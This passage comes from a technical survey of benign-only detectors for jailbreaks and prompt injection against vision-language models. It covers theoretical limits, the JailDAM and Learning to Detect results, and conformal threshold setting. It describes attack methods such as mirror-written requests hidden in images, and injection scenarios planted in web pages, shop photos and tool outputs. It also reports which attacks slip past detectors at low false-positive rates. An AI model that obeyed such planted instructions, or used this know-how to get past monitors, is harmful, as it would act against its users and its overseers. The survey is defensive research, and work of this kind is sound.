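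This result proves that such an arrangement can exist, but not that real attacks have it. It does rule out a detector that works for every kind of unusual input. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers must specify which unfamiliar inputs they want to detect, because a score that improves at detecting some will get worse at detecting others.

Detectors also fail on ordinary data sets. Image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of objects and animals, assign a higher likelihood to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images, so flagging low-likelihood images does worse than chance at telling the two apart. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) offers one explanation, based on the observation that a model's typical outputs may lie outside its region of highest density. If a coin lands heads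 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but almost every sequence that actually occurs has about 750 heads. House numbers could similarly lie in a region with high density but hardly any total probability.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject this explanation for image data because it implies that the process behind CIFAR-10 could eventually produce a picture of a house number. They attribute the problem to errors in the fitted model and show that small errors are enough to cause it. Suppose there are a million possible benign images, all equally likely, and 10,000 strange images that never occur. A model that wrongly gives the strange images 1% of the total probability assigns one in a million to each of them and only 0.99 in a million to each benign image. The model would rarely generate a strange image, yet it scores every strange image as more normal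 than any benign one. A fitted score can therefore miss even attacks that lie entirely outside the benign distribution.

If benign inputs and attacks overlap, no detector can separate them perfectly. In the extreme case where half of all attacks follow the same distribution as benign inputs, a detector with an FPR of 1% can catch at most 50.5% of attacks. Overlap seems more plausible for prompts than for house numbers and animals. A security trainer may upload a file containing a well-known injection and ask for an explanation, while an attacker may hide the same text in an email. A detector that scores only that text receives the same input in both cases.

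When benign and anomalous inputs overlap, a worse model of benign data can make a better detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath treated one image generator as the true benign distribution and trained a second generator on 40,000 of its outputs. They then used each model's densities to detect photographs of celebrities. The true model had an AUROC of 0.96, and the imperfect copy had 0.98. The copy's errors happened to be larger on the faces, which moved their scores further from those of the benign images. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that fits benign data more closely will catch more attacks.

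### How coordinates change the ranking

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is an unreliable guide even without estimation errors, because it depends on how the developer measures the input. If *z* = *f(x)* is a reversible change of coordinates, then in one dimension

*p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|*

Density falls where *f* stretches the scale and rises where *f* compresses it. In several dimensions, a determinant that measures the change in volume replaces *f′(x)*.

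The scale used to measure prompt length can change which of two prompts looks more anomalous, even though the prompts and their probabilities stay the same. Suppose the natural logarithm of benign prompt length follows a Gaussian centred on the logarithm of 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1. When length is measured in tokens, a 20-token prompt has about 3.5 times the density of a 200-token prompt, so the longer prompt looks more anomalous. On the logarithmic scale, the 200-token prompt has about 2.9 times the density of the 20-token prompt, so the shorter one looks more anomalous.

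In theory, changing coordinates can alter densities without limit. One reversible change makes the benign distribution uniform, so every input has the same density and no score based on density can distinguish them. Le Lan and Dinh also prove that, under mild conditions, a developer could give every input any positive density by choosing suitable coordinates. Converting the data to a standard shape such as a Gaussian doesn't solve the problem, because in two or more dimensions some transformation always swaps the densities of a normal input and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

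Changing coordinates doesn't affect the likelihood ratio, because it divides *p(x | attack)* and *p(x | benign)* by the same factor, which cancels. But the uniform assumption means something different on each scale, since attacks spread evenly over token counts are not spread evenly over the logarithms of those counts.

The argument has a gap for inputs that never occur in benign data. Their benign density is zero in every coordinate system, so Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that no change of coordinates can rank them above benign inputs. Le Lan and Dinh instead assume that the benign density is positive everywhere, and note that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the images would make it so. A finite sample cannot show which side is right. Benign and attack prompts plausibly overlap, so for prompts the assumption of positive density seems safer.

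Few developers would use the contrived transformations in the proofs, but routine ones, such as taking logarithms or adjusting an image's brightness curve, can also change the order of density scores because they stretch some parts of the scale more than others. Multiplying every value by a constant doesn't change the order, since it divides every density by the same factor. Text is partly exempt because it consists of discrete tokens. Relabeling the tokens doesn't change their probabilities, although splitting the text into tokens differently can.

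### What benign data can teach

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study how far more data can help, by letting the number of training examples grow without limit. They call out-of-distribution detection learnable if some algorithm, trained only on familiar data, approaches the lowest error that any classifier in a chosen family can achieve. The same rate of approach must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

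A necessary condition, when the share of unfamiliar inputs is unknown, is

*min R = (1 − α) min R_in + α min R_out* for every *α* from 0 up to 1

Here *R_in* is the error on familiar inputs, *R_out* is the error on unfamiliar ones, *α* is the weight on unfamiliar inputs, and *R* is the weighted total, (1 − *α*)*R_in* + *α R_out*. For a benign-only detector, the condition requires that the lowest false-positive rate and the lowest miss rate be achievable together.

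The condition fails when benign inputs and attacks overlap. Suppose a detector can separate all inputs perfectly except in one region, which contains 20% of benign inputs and 30% of attacks. If it passes the region, it misses 30% of attacks, and if it flags the region, its FPR is 20%. With *α* = 0.1, the weighted error is 0.03 for passing and 0.18 for flagging. With *α* = 0.9, it is 0.27 for passing and 0.02 for flagging. The right choice depends on *α*, but benign training data contain no information about *α* or about which attacks fall in the region. From this, Fang and colleagues prove that, except for trivial families of classifiers, OOD detection is not learnable if the unfamiliar inputs can have any distribution.

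Learning to detect attacks can be impossible even when attacks and benign inputs do not overlap. A further impossibility result shows this for classifier families of limited flexibility, provided that every input would be flagged by at least one classifier in the family and there is no cap on how many inputs a classifier can accept. Roughly, a finite sample of benign inputs leaves gaps, and a new input in a gap could be either a rare benign input or an attack.

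Fang and colleagues' positive results hold only under restrictions. For fully connected neural networks and distributions without overlap, OOD detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but a colour image of 336 by 336 pixels with 256 levels per value has 256³³⁸⁶⁸⁸ possible versions. With that many possibilities, a guarantee about ever-larger samples has little practical value. Fang and colleagues are more optimistic about images that clearly differ from the training images in both subject and style. House numbers and animal photographs fit that description better than a harmful question attached to an ordinary photograph.

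An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), also covers functions that rank inputs, which is closer to how an anomaly score works. It again finds that learnability requires special conditions. These results all concern worst-case guarantees, so a particular detector may still work well against the attacks in circulation. A developer has to test it on real attacks to find out.

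### Representations that carry safety information

The strongest reply to these limits is that the mathematics is correct but may matter less in practice. A detector scores the representation *φ(x)*, so the assumption about attacks has to hold only among representations. If the protected model maps harmless inputs into a compact region and harmful ones outside it, low benign density is a reasonable sign of an attack. A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests must respond differently to at least some of them, so its hidden states plausibly differ between harmful and harmless inputs in this way.

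In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection*, a benign-only Mahalanobis score still had a high AUROC when FLAVA embeddings replaced LLaVA's hidden states, so most of the separation in that test probably didn't depend on LLaVA's safety training. In a harder test with inputs from many sources, a logistic classifier on FLAVA embeddings had an AUROC of only 0.617, even though it was trained on attacks. The best detector using LLaVA's hidden states averaged 0.986, but it was also trained on attacks and used a more elaborate method. Hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information about harm, but a benign-only score may not pick it up.

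An unusual input need not be an attack, because hidden states encode subject, language and image style as well as harm. Mahalanobis distance rises when a hidden state departs from the benign average by a lot relative to the variation among benign inputs, which can happen with a medical scan as well as a forbidden request. A good representation must therefore keep differences related to harm and suppress the others. JailDAM's CLIP-based features didn't suppress them well enough, since its precision fell sharply when the same paper added unfamiliar harmless inputs.

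The reply also depends on information about attacks. Developers train a model to refuse by using examples or descriptions of harm, so a detector that relies on the model's hidden states indirectly uses that information, even if its own training data are entirely benign. Jailbreaks are also the inputs on which safety training fails. A model may still represent a request as harmful while complying with it, but the developer has to check this for each kind of attack. Contrastive scores, which compare an input with both benign and malicious examples, estimate the likelihood ratio more directly, though those in the paper missed multi-turn attacks when their training data contained none.

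### Robust detection and robust classification

Adversarially perturbed images raise a separate difficulty, because a detector must handle the worst alteration an attacker can find. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time is unlimited, detecting a tampered image is not much easier than classifying it correctly.

In his setting, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *ε* on an image *x* if it classifies *x* correctly and, for every altered image within *ε* of *x*, either rejects the image or classifies it correctly. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance *ε*/2:

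1. Run the detector on the altered image *x̂*. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects *x̂*, search all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that it accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose *x̂* is within *ε*/2 of the original image *x*. The search can always succeed, since *x* is in range and the detector accepts it. Any image *x′* the search finds is at most *ε*/2 from *x̂*, and therefore at most *ε* from *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and has accepted *x′*, so its label for *x′* must be correct.

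However, step 2 can be too slow to be practical. For a deep network, it requires searching a vast continuous space, and no efficient method is sure to succeed, so the construction doesn't provide a usable classifier. Still, it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr argues that this matters because progress on robust classifiers appears to depend more on data than on computing power.

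The theorem is therefore most useful for judging published claims. A claim that an image detector is 90% robust to pixel changes of up to 8/255 implies that a classifier exists that is 90% robust to changes of up to 4/255. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained on CIFAR-10 without extra data was about 79% robust at 4/255. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

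The result holds for any measure of distance, but it assumes a fixed set of correct labels, so it applies directly to image classifiers and only by analogy to a vision-language model that answers in free text. It also doesn't cover attacks that can't be made by slightly altering a benign input, such as a newly written role-play prompt. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate, whatever kind of attack they use, so a TPR measured on existing attacks is likely to overstate the detector's performance against adapted ones.

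## Benign-only detectors for vision-language models

JailDAM and Learning to Detect train an autoencoder on harmless inputs and try to give it a representation that reflects harm. JailDAM builds this representation from written descriptions of forbidden content, while Learning to Detect builds it from examples of harmful requests.

### JailDAM's memory of harmful concepts

Nian and colleagues designed JailDAM to work without access to the protected model's hidden states, so it can also screen inputs to commercial models. It mainly targets attacks that put a forbidden request inside an image.

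JailDAM starts with a list of harmful concepts. For each category in a content policy, it prompts GPT-4o for short phrases that name the category's typical features, the broader classes it belongs to and the contexts where it appears. The phrases for privacy include "personal data", "tracking pixels" and "phishing attempts". JailDAM uses 40 phrases per category, and CLIP converts them into embeddings that form the detector's memory.

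Many of the phrases name topics rather than harmful acts. The list for hate speech includes "social media posts", "online forums" and "hate crime legislation", so a law student's question could closely match several entries. Similarity to a phrase is therefore weak evidence of an attack. JailDAM learns which patterns of similarity are usual among harmless inputs, rather than using similarity directly as the score.

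To compute those patterns, CLIP embeds the input's text and image separately. Each embedding then gives a list of features:

*Z = softmax(E(S) Pᵀ / √d)*

Here *E(S)* is the embedding of the text or image, *P* contains the memory's embeddings, and *d* is the number of dimensions. The softmax function turns the similarities into positive numbers that add up to 1. JailDAM joins the text and image features into a single list.

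The softmax depends only on the differences between the scaled similarities, so it discards their overall level. With three concepts, similarities of 2, 0 and 0 give features of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, and similarities of 5, 3 and 3 give exactly the same features. The features therefore show which concepts an input resembles most, but not how closely it resembles harmful content overall.

An autoencoder then learns to reconstruct the features of safe inputs, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score. If each safe training image is roughly equally similar to all the concepts, an image that strongly matches "illegal weapons" would be hard to reconstruct, whether it came from an attacker or from a museum's sword collection. This may help explain why JailDAM's precision falls on unfamiliar harmless inputs.

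Nian and colleagues varied the number of concepts per category from 5 to 100. The AUROC rose sharply between 5 and 15 concepts, levelled off between 15 and 40, and then declined slightly. Training took about 15 minutes, and the detector scored inputs about 60 times faster than the next-fastest detector in their comparison.

### Updating the memory during use

JailDAM continues to change its memory after deployment so that it can follow new attacks. A counter records how often the detector uses each stored embedding. When an input's largest softmax value exceeds a set level, JailDAM replaces the least-used embedding with a residual, the part of the new input that the memory doesn't already cover:

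*R = S − Σ wᵢ Pᵢ*

Here, *S* is the input's embedding. The sum covers the *K* most similar stored embeddings, with weights *wᵢ* that add up to 1 and are larger for closer matches. For example, if *K* = 1, the closest stored embedding is (1, 0) and the new input's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), then the residual is (−0.2, 0.6). It points mostly along the second axis, where the stored embedding is zero. JailDAM then scores the input against the updated memory.

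The paper gives two incompatible conditions for an update. In its equation and main text, an update occurs when the input closely matches a stored concept, but in the caption of its overview figure, an update occurs when similarity is low. The first rule would mostly add variants of known harms, while the second would add anything unfamiliar, including harmless new topics.

Nian and colleagues measured the effect of updating on three collections of jailbreaks. MM-SafetyBench pairs forbidden questions with related images, FigStep puts the forbidden request into the image, and JailBreakV-28K combines jailbreaks developed for text models with image-based ones. The AUROC values were:

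| Collection | Without updating | With updating |
|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 0.904 | 0.947 |
| FigStep | 0.838 | 0.945 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.853 | 0.873 |

The paper's main results give higher values for the full detector on FigStep (0.961) and JailBreakV-28K (0.947), so the size of the improvement on those two collections is uncertain. Across all three collections, JailDAM had an AUROC of 0.955. The best competing detector, GradSafe, which uses the protected model's gradients, reached 0.851.

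The improvement may also depend on the mix of inputs. The test set contained 528 jailbreaks and 218 harmless inputs, so attacks made up 71% of the inputs that could trigger an update. In a service where attacks are rare, harmless inputs would probably trigger most of the updates. Residuals from ordinary requests would then replace descriptions of harm, but the autoencoder was trained on features computed from the original memory. An attacker could also send inputs to try to overwrite useful entries. A test on a long stream of mostly harmless traffic would show whether updating still helps, but Nian and colleagues don't report one.

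### Learning to Detect's layer probabilities

The layer classifiers in Learning to Detect, by Liang and colleagues, are linear. From the hidden state *eₗ* at the input's last token, the classifier for layer *l* computes the probability that the input is unsafe:

*pₗ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(wₗ · eₗ + bₗ)))*

Training sets the weights *wₗ* and the constant *bₗ*. If the sum *wₗ · eₗ + bₗ* is 0, the probability is 0.5. A sum of 3 gives about 0.95, and a sum of −3 gives about 0.05.

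The classifiers learn from 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs. The safe questions come from GQA, a data set of questions about pictures, and the unsafe ones come from AdvBench, a collection of openly harmful requests. Liang and colleagues used an image generator to make a matching picture for every text, so the classifiers couldn't separate the groups by whether a picture was real or synthetic. They measured each classifier's accuracy on another 100 pairs and kept only the layers where it reached 90%. Some classifiers passed 90% as early as the fourth layer.

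In the remaining layers, jailbreaks had higher average probabilities than safe inputs but lower ones than openly harmful requests, although the classifiers had not been trained on any jailbreaks. Liang and colleagues suggest that signs of the harmful request remain in the intermediate layers because attackers optimise jailbreaks to change the model's final output.

Although safe and attacked inputs had different average values, their ranges at individual layers overlapped by more than 40% on average in each of the three models tested. Flagging an input whenever any layer exceeded its own threshold gave an AUROC of only 0.857 to 0.875, depending on the model.

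An autoencoder can do better because it learns how the layers vary together. Suppose the probabilities of safe inputs always rise by 0.1 from one layer to the next, as in (0, 0.1, 0.2) or (0.2, 0.3, 0.4). An attack at (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) is within the safe range at every layer but doesn't follow the pattern. An autoencoder that had learned the pattern perfectly would rebuild the attack as (0.1, 0.2, 0.3), with a squared error of 0.02. It would rebuild the safe inputs with no error.

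The autoencoder trains on 320 safe inputs and is validated on another 80. Training takes about 12 seconds for the classifiers and 2 seconds for the autoencoder. Scoring an input takes 0.25 to 0.62 seconds, depending on the model.

### Six attacks on three models

Liang and colleagues tested the detector on three open vision-language models. They compared 400 safe inputs from MM-Vet v2 with attacked inputs from six methods. For five of the methods, they started from 400 forbidden questions in MM-SafetyBench and applied the attack to each. The sixth, HADES, came with its own data. The AUROC values were:

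| Attack | How it works | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-Attack | Presents the request as a flowchart | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| JOOD | Transforms the input into an unfamiliar form | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.968 |
| HADES | Constructs and perturbs a harmful image | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| MML | Scrambles the request across text and image | 0.965 | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| VAJM | Perturbs the image using gradients | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
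| UMK | Perturbs the image and adds a computed text prefix | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.992 |
| Average | | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.971 |

The averages hardly changed when Liang and colleagues repeated the test with all 517 inputs from MM-Vet v2 and, for most of the attacks, more than 1,600 attacked inputs.

Detection was weakest on MML for every model. In one example, the prompt asks for help with a game and describes a screen in a villain's lair. The forbidden request appears on the screen in mirror writing, and the prompt lists the request's words in scrambled order, so the model must reconstruct the request before answering. This attack had a lower anomaly score than a harmless MM-Vet v2 input that asked for Python code to reproduce a figure.

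The weakness is much clearer at a low false-positive rate. With the threshold set for a 1% rate, the detector caught none of the MML attacks on any of the three models. On LLaVA, it caught 98.0% of HADES attacks but only 22.3% of UMK attacks, and its average detection rate over all six attack methods was 48.7%. The averages on Qwen2.5-VL and CogVLM were 76.4% and 71.7%.

The AUROC can be 0.965 while the TPR is zero because the MML scores are so close together. A companion paper on the same design, *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), reports that on LLaVA every MML attack scored between 0.443 and 0.536, while the highest-scoring harmless input from MM-Vet v2 reached 0.747. The AUROC implies that a random harmless input outscores a random MML attack about 3.5% of the time. Since the attacks have nearly equal scores,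 roughly the same 3.5% of harmless inputs outscore all of them. A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless inputs must therefore be higher than every MML score.

The companion paper also shows how much the result depends on the choice of benign inputs. It tested the detector on five of the six attacks, once with 400 benign inputs from another benchmark, SEED-Bench, and once with 400 from MM-Vet v2. With SEED-Bench, the average AUROC was 0.9999 on all three models. With MM-Vet v2, it was 0.980 on LLaVA, 0.982 on Qwen2.5-VL and 0.968 on CogVLM. On LLaVA, the detector ranked about 0.01% of attack-and-benign pairs in the wrong order with SEED-Bench and about 2% with MM-Vet v2. No SEED-Bench input scored above 0.238 on that model, so a threshold set for an FPR of 1% on SEED-Bench caught every MML attack.

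One possible reason is that the layer classifiers learned to separate inputs by form as well as by harm. Their safe examples were all GQA questions about pictures and their unsafe examples were all AdvBench requests, so they could have learned to treat questions about a picture as safe and requests to produce something as unsafe. The MM-Vet v2 input asking for Python code would then look somewhat unsafe. Fomin's finding that classifiers can recognise the data set a prompt came from makes this explanation plausible, though neither paper on Learning to Detect tests it directly.

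Liang and colleagues provide some evidence against a simple version of this explanation. They replaced AdvBench with HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, and the average AUROC stayed at 0.984 or above on all three models. But the swap changed only the harmful examples, so the classifiers could still have learned what was distinctive about GQA.

They also scored harmless questions about art, computer science and mathematics from MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems. On LLaVA, the average scores were 0.029, 0.102 and 0.113, far below the average for every attack, which was at least 0.480. But false alarms come from the highest-scoring harmless inputs, and an average gives little information about those. MM-Vet v2 also had a low average, 0.104, yet its highest scores were high enough that the detector missed every MML attack at an FPR of 1%.

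### How far each detector is benign-only

In Learning to Detect, only the autoencoder is trained solely on benign inputs, since the layer classifiers learn from harmful requests. The companion paper tested a version without those classifiers, in which the autoencoder rebuilt the raw hidden states from all layers. This version's average AUROC ranged from 0.151 to 0.483 across the three models, which is worse than guessing, because it tended to rebuild attacks more accurately than harmless test inputs.

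The ablation shows that the layer classifiers, which use information about harmful requests, account for much of the system's success. It does not show that every strictly benign-only detector will fail, because the raw representation has about 131,000 numbers per input (32 layers of 4,096 each), far too many for an autoencoder to model well from 320 examples.

Liang and colleagues also added harmful examples to the autoencoder's training, with a penalty for rebuilding them too accurately. This improved detection of some attacks and worsened detection of others, but didn't reliably improve the detector overall. On CogVLM, the AUROC rose from 0.880 to 0.991 for MML and fell from 0.968 to 0.901 for JOOD. The changes went in the same directions on the other two models. Averaged over all attacks, the AUROC rose slightly on LLaVA, fell from 0.984 to 0.973 on Qwen2.5-VL and stayed at 0.971 on CogVLM.

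JailDAM's score also depends on more than harmless inputs, because GPT-4o's phrases determine every feature the autoencoder receives. The updates take JailDAM further from the strict definition, since any input, including an attack, can alter the memory.

Both detectors still do without examples of jailbreaks. Policies and openly harmful requests are easier to obtain and probably change more slowly.

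### A plain Mahalanobis score on JailDAM's test

A much simpler detector did better than JailDAM on a test modelled on JailDAM's own. The Mahalanobis scores that *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* fitted to 414 benign inputs, using either LLaVA's 16th layer or FLAVA embeddings, had no memory of harmful concepts, no trained network on top of the representation and no updating. The paper compares their AUROC values with JailDAM's:

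| Detector | Overall | MM-SafetyBench | FigStep | JailBreakV-28K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, LLaVA hidden states | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Mahalanobis, FLAVA embeddings | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.982 | 0.991 |
| JailDAM | 0.955 | 0.913 | 0.961 | 0.947 |

Access to hidden states explains only part of the difference. The FLAVA version uses a separate encoder, as JailDAM does with CLIP, and still had a higher AUROC on every collection.

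The detectors may have been tested on different harmless inputs. JailDAM's overall value matches the one in its original paper, which used harmless inputs from the first version of MM-Vet, while the Mahalanobis scores used the second version. JailDAM's value on MM-SafetyBench also differs from the 0.947 that Nian and colleagues report. A gap of a few hundredths is therefore weak evidence about which detector is better.

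A stronger conclusion is that the test was easy. All the harmless inputs came from MM-Vet v2, so the test didn't check whether the Mahalanobis detectors could distinguish an attack from an unfamiliar but harmless question.

The failed autoencoder in the companion paper to *Learning to Detect* fits this interpretation. Like the Mahalanobis detector on LLaVA, it used only safe inputs and raw hidden states, but its safe training questions came from GQA and its harmless test inputs from SEED-Bench. Its AUROC was below 0.5, compared with 0.994 for the Mahalanobis detector, whose harmless training and test inputs shared a source. The two experiments also differed in their scoring methods, layers and attacks, so the change of source may not be the whole explanation. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* could have isolated the effect of the source by refitting the Mahalanobis score to GQA and testing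 it on MM-Vet v2.

The full version of Learning to Detect passed a harder test than JailDAM in this respect, because its harmless training and test inputs came from different benchmarks. Its AUROC of 0.98 is therefore better evidence that it detects attacks than the same score on JailDAM's test would be. The test still covers only a few kinds of harmless input, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't account for attackers who deliberately manipulate the hidden states.

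### What "normal" would mean for prompt injection

All of these results concern jailbreaks. FigStep and MML hide instructions inside images, but those instructions are forbidden requests. None of the papers tests prompt injections, so their AUROC values don't measure how well a benign-only detector would catch injections in multimodal inputs.

The detectors also may not transfer to prompt injections. An attacker might hide an instruction in a web page for an assistant to add a meeting to the user's calendar. The instruction has little to do with weapons, fraud or hate speech, so it may not produce an unusual pattern of similarities in JailDAM. The classifiers in Learning to Detect learned to recognise harmful requests, so they might assign it a low unsafe probability at every layer. Representing inputs by how they relate to harmful content helps against jailbreaks but could make a detector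 miss injections like this one.

A benign-only injection detector would instead have to learn what an application's outside content normally looks like, or how the application normally behaves after reading it. What counts as normal depends on the type of content. The designs below are based on how injections work, and the papers on JailDAM, Learning to Detect and the Mahalanobis baseline give no error rates for them.

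In an application that processes invoices, normal text consists of names, dates, amounts and payment terms. A sentence addressed to an AI model would be improbable there, so a language model trained on ordinary invoices could give it a high anomaly score. An application that accepts any document also receives recipes, manuals and emails, which routinely contain instructions. Readable injections would be hard to detect among them, as they were for the perplexity filter tested for Gemini.

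A photograph of a shop door normally shows the shop's name, its opening hours and perhaps a notice about deliveries. An attacker might add a small line telling the model to recommend a different shop. That line may barely change a single embedding of the whole photograph, for the same reason that averaging perplexity over a long prompt can hide a short suffix. Scoring each region separately, or extracting the text and scoring it alone, would make the line easier to detect. But a detector that scores only the text would miss an injection made by perturbing pixels, which needs no visible words.

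An agent that operates a computer from screenshots sees menus, buttons, advertisements and pop-up windows. Many of these contain instructions, such as to click a button or enter a password, so instructions are normal in benign screenshots. The detector would have to learn which instructions usually appear in each part of a program. That knowledge can suddenly go out of date, since a redesigned page or a new cookie notice looks different from the training data without being an attack.

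**Tool outputs.** Output from an agent's tools often has a fixed structure, which makes it easier to define what is normal. A bank record might contain a date, an amount, a payee and a note. A developer could fit a separate score to each field, and a full sentence in the amount field would be clearly anomalous. An attacker would use the note, where free text is expected, and the detector would face the same problem as with documents. Rare but legitimate messages, such as the "Password updated." that PIGuard misjudged, are also likely to cause false alarms if the training data lack them.

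**Action sequences.** A detector can also ignore the content and monitor what the agent does after reading it. Normality is then a probability for each action, given the user's request and the earlier actions:

*s(aₜ) = −log p(aₜ | request, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)*

Suppose an agent sends an email in 1% of harmless tasks where the user asks only for a summary. Sending one has a score of about 4.6, the negative natural logarithm of its probability. If the user asks the agent to email the summary to a colleague, the probability might be 90%, and the same action has a score of about 0.1. Without the request as input, the detector could not distinguish the two cases. The method resembles scoring each entry in a computer log given the entries before it.

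A detector that monitors actions doesn't depend on how the injection looks, so the same detector could cover text, images and screenshots. It would still miss some attacks. If an injection changes only the recipient of an email the user asked for, the sequence of actions stays normal, and the detector has to examine the address as well. If an injection changes only the wording of a summary, there may be no unusual action at all. By the time an action looks anomalous, the agent has already accepted the injected instruction, so the detector has to score each action before the agent carries it out.

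## Setting the threshold from benign data

An anomaly score produces alarms only once the developer has chosen a threshold. Without attack examples, a developer can't weigh missed attacks against false alarms, but benign data are enough to set the false-positive rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Hold out a calibration set *C* of benign inputs that play no part in training.
2. Score these inputs with the finished detector.
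3. Choose a target FPR, *α*.
4. Set the threshold *τ* so that a share *α* of the calibration scores lies above it.

In the notation of Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*,

*τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})*

where *Q₁₋α* is the (1 − *α*) quantile. With a target of 5%, for example, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the calibration scores.

Holding out the calibration set matters because a detector usually gives lower scores to its training inputs than to new ones. For example, an autoencoder reconstructs its training inputs more accurately. A threshold set on the training inputs would be too low, and the detector would flag more new benign inputs than intended. Trying many settings and keeping the one that looks best on the calibration set is a subtler version of the same mistake.

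The exact definition of a quantile also matters when the calibration set is small. With 100 scores, one common software convention places the 0.99 quantile just above the second-highest score. On average, about 2% of new benign inputs would then exceed the threshold, twice the 1% target.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value makes the procedure exact. It compares the score of a new input *x* with the scores of *n* calibration inputs:

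*p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)*

The detector flags *x* if *p(x)* ≤ *α*. If four of 199 calibration inputs score at least as high as *x*, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(199 + 1), or 2.5%, so the detector flags *x* at a target of 5% but not 1%.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes the guarantee that if *x* is benign, the probability that *p(x)* ≤ *α* is at most *α*. The argument uses only ranks. If the new input comes from the same source as the *n* calibration inputs and there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores. The detector flags the input when its score is among the top *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is *α*(*n* + 1) rounded down, so it flags a benign input with probability *ℓ*/(*n* + 1). This rule is the same as setting the threshold at the *ℓ*-th highest calibration score.

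The conformal threshold's guarantee holds for any scoring method and any distribution of benign inputs. By contrast, a threshold for Mahalanobis distance that assumes benign data are Gaussian would give the wrong FPR if they weren't. The conformal guarantee doesn't cover attacks, and a p-value of 1% does not mean that the input has a 99% chance of being an attack.

The formula also sets a minimum size for the calibration set. If *α*(*n* + 1) is below 1, *ℓ* is zero and the detector never flags anything. A target of 1% therefore needs at least 99 calibration inputs, a target of 0.1% needs 999, and a target of 0.01% needs 9,999.

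The only condition is that the calibration inputs and the new benign input are exchangeable, meaning every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent draws from a single distribution meet this condition, but a thousand messages from five customers don't if the next message comes from a sixth. Benign shift also violates the condition. When Tehabsim and colleagues set a threshold for a 5% FPR on curated instructions, one detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of real users' prompts, depending on the protected model.

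### The false-positive rate of the set in hand

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. The threshold from any particular set may have an FPR above or below that average. Bates and colleagues point out that the average may not reassure someone who has only one set.

If the scores are continuous, so that ties have probability zero, the FPR of the set in hand follows a Beta distribution with parameters *ℓ* and *n* + 1 − *ℓ*. For a threshold at the highest of 100 calibration scores, *ℓ* is 1 and the expected FPR is 1/101, or about 1%. The probability that the actual FPR exceeds some value *f* is

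*(1 − f)¹⁰⁰*

because all 100 calibration inputs must then have scored below a level that a share *f* of benign inputs exceeds. This probability is 37% for *f* = 1% and 13% for *f* = 2%. It falls to 5% at *f* = 2.95%, so about one calibration set in twenty gives an FPR of roughly 3% or more. The developer can't tell from the 100 scores whether theirs is one of those sets.

Larger calibration sets reduce the spread. This table gives the FPR that one set in twenty exceeds:

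| Calibration inputs | Target of 1% | Target of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | No alarms possible |
| 1,000 | 1.6% | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.16% |

The relative spread is roughly proportional to 1/√(*nα*), so it depends on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold, not just on the size of the set. Bates and colleagues note that with 1,600 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, the FPR could quite possibly exceed 1.5%. Under the Beta distribution, the probability of this is about 3%.

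A developer can guard against an unlucky calibration set by choosing a stricter threshold. With 1,000 calibration inputs, setting the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth keeps the FPR below 1% for at least 95% of calibration sets. This lowers the average FPR to about 0.5%, so the detector will probably miss more attacks. Bates and colleagues offer a more general correction. It raises every p-value enough that, for a chosen share of calibration sets, every possible target FPR is valid at once. With 1,000 inputs and a share of 90%, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. The developer can then choose a target after seeing the scores.

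Small differences in FPR can greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. Tehabsim and colleagues tested the detector by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, which compares a prompt's hidden states with those of benign and malicious examples. They used jailbreaks that add a computed suffix to a request. On the Llama-2 chat model, the detector caught 11.4% of them at an FPR of 5.4% and all of them at an FPR of 7.6%. If a developer had aimed for an FPR of 5% using 200 calibration prompts, roughly one calibration set in twenty would have given an FPR of 7.6% or more. The random choice of calibration prompts could therefore decide whether the detector caught nearly all of these attacks or very few.

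The AUROC for the same attacks was 0.942, which does not reflect this sensitivity. Tehabsim and colleagues tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals, and strict targets lowered detection rates for all of them. With thresholds set for a 1% FPR on real users' prompts, none caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve kinds of jailbreak, although the average AUROC was as high as 0.962.

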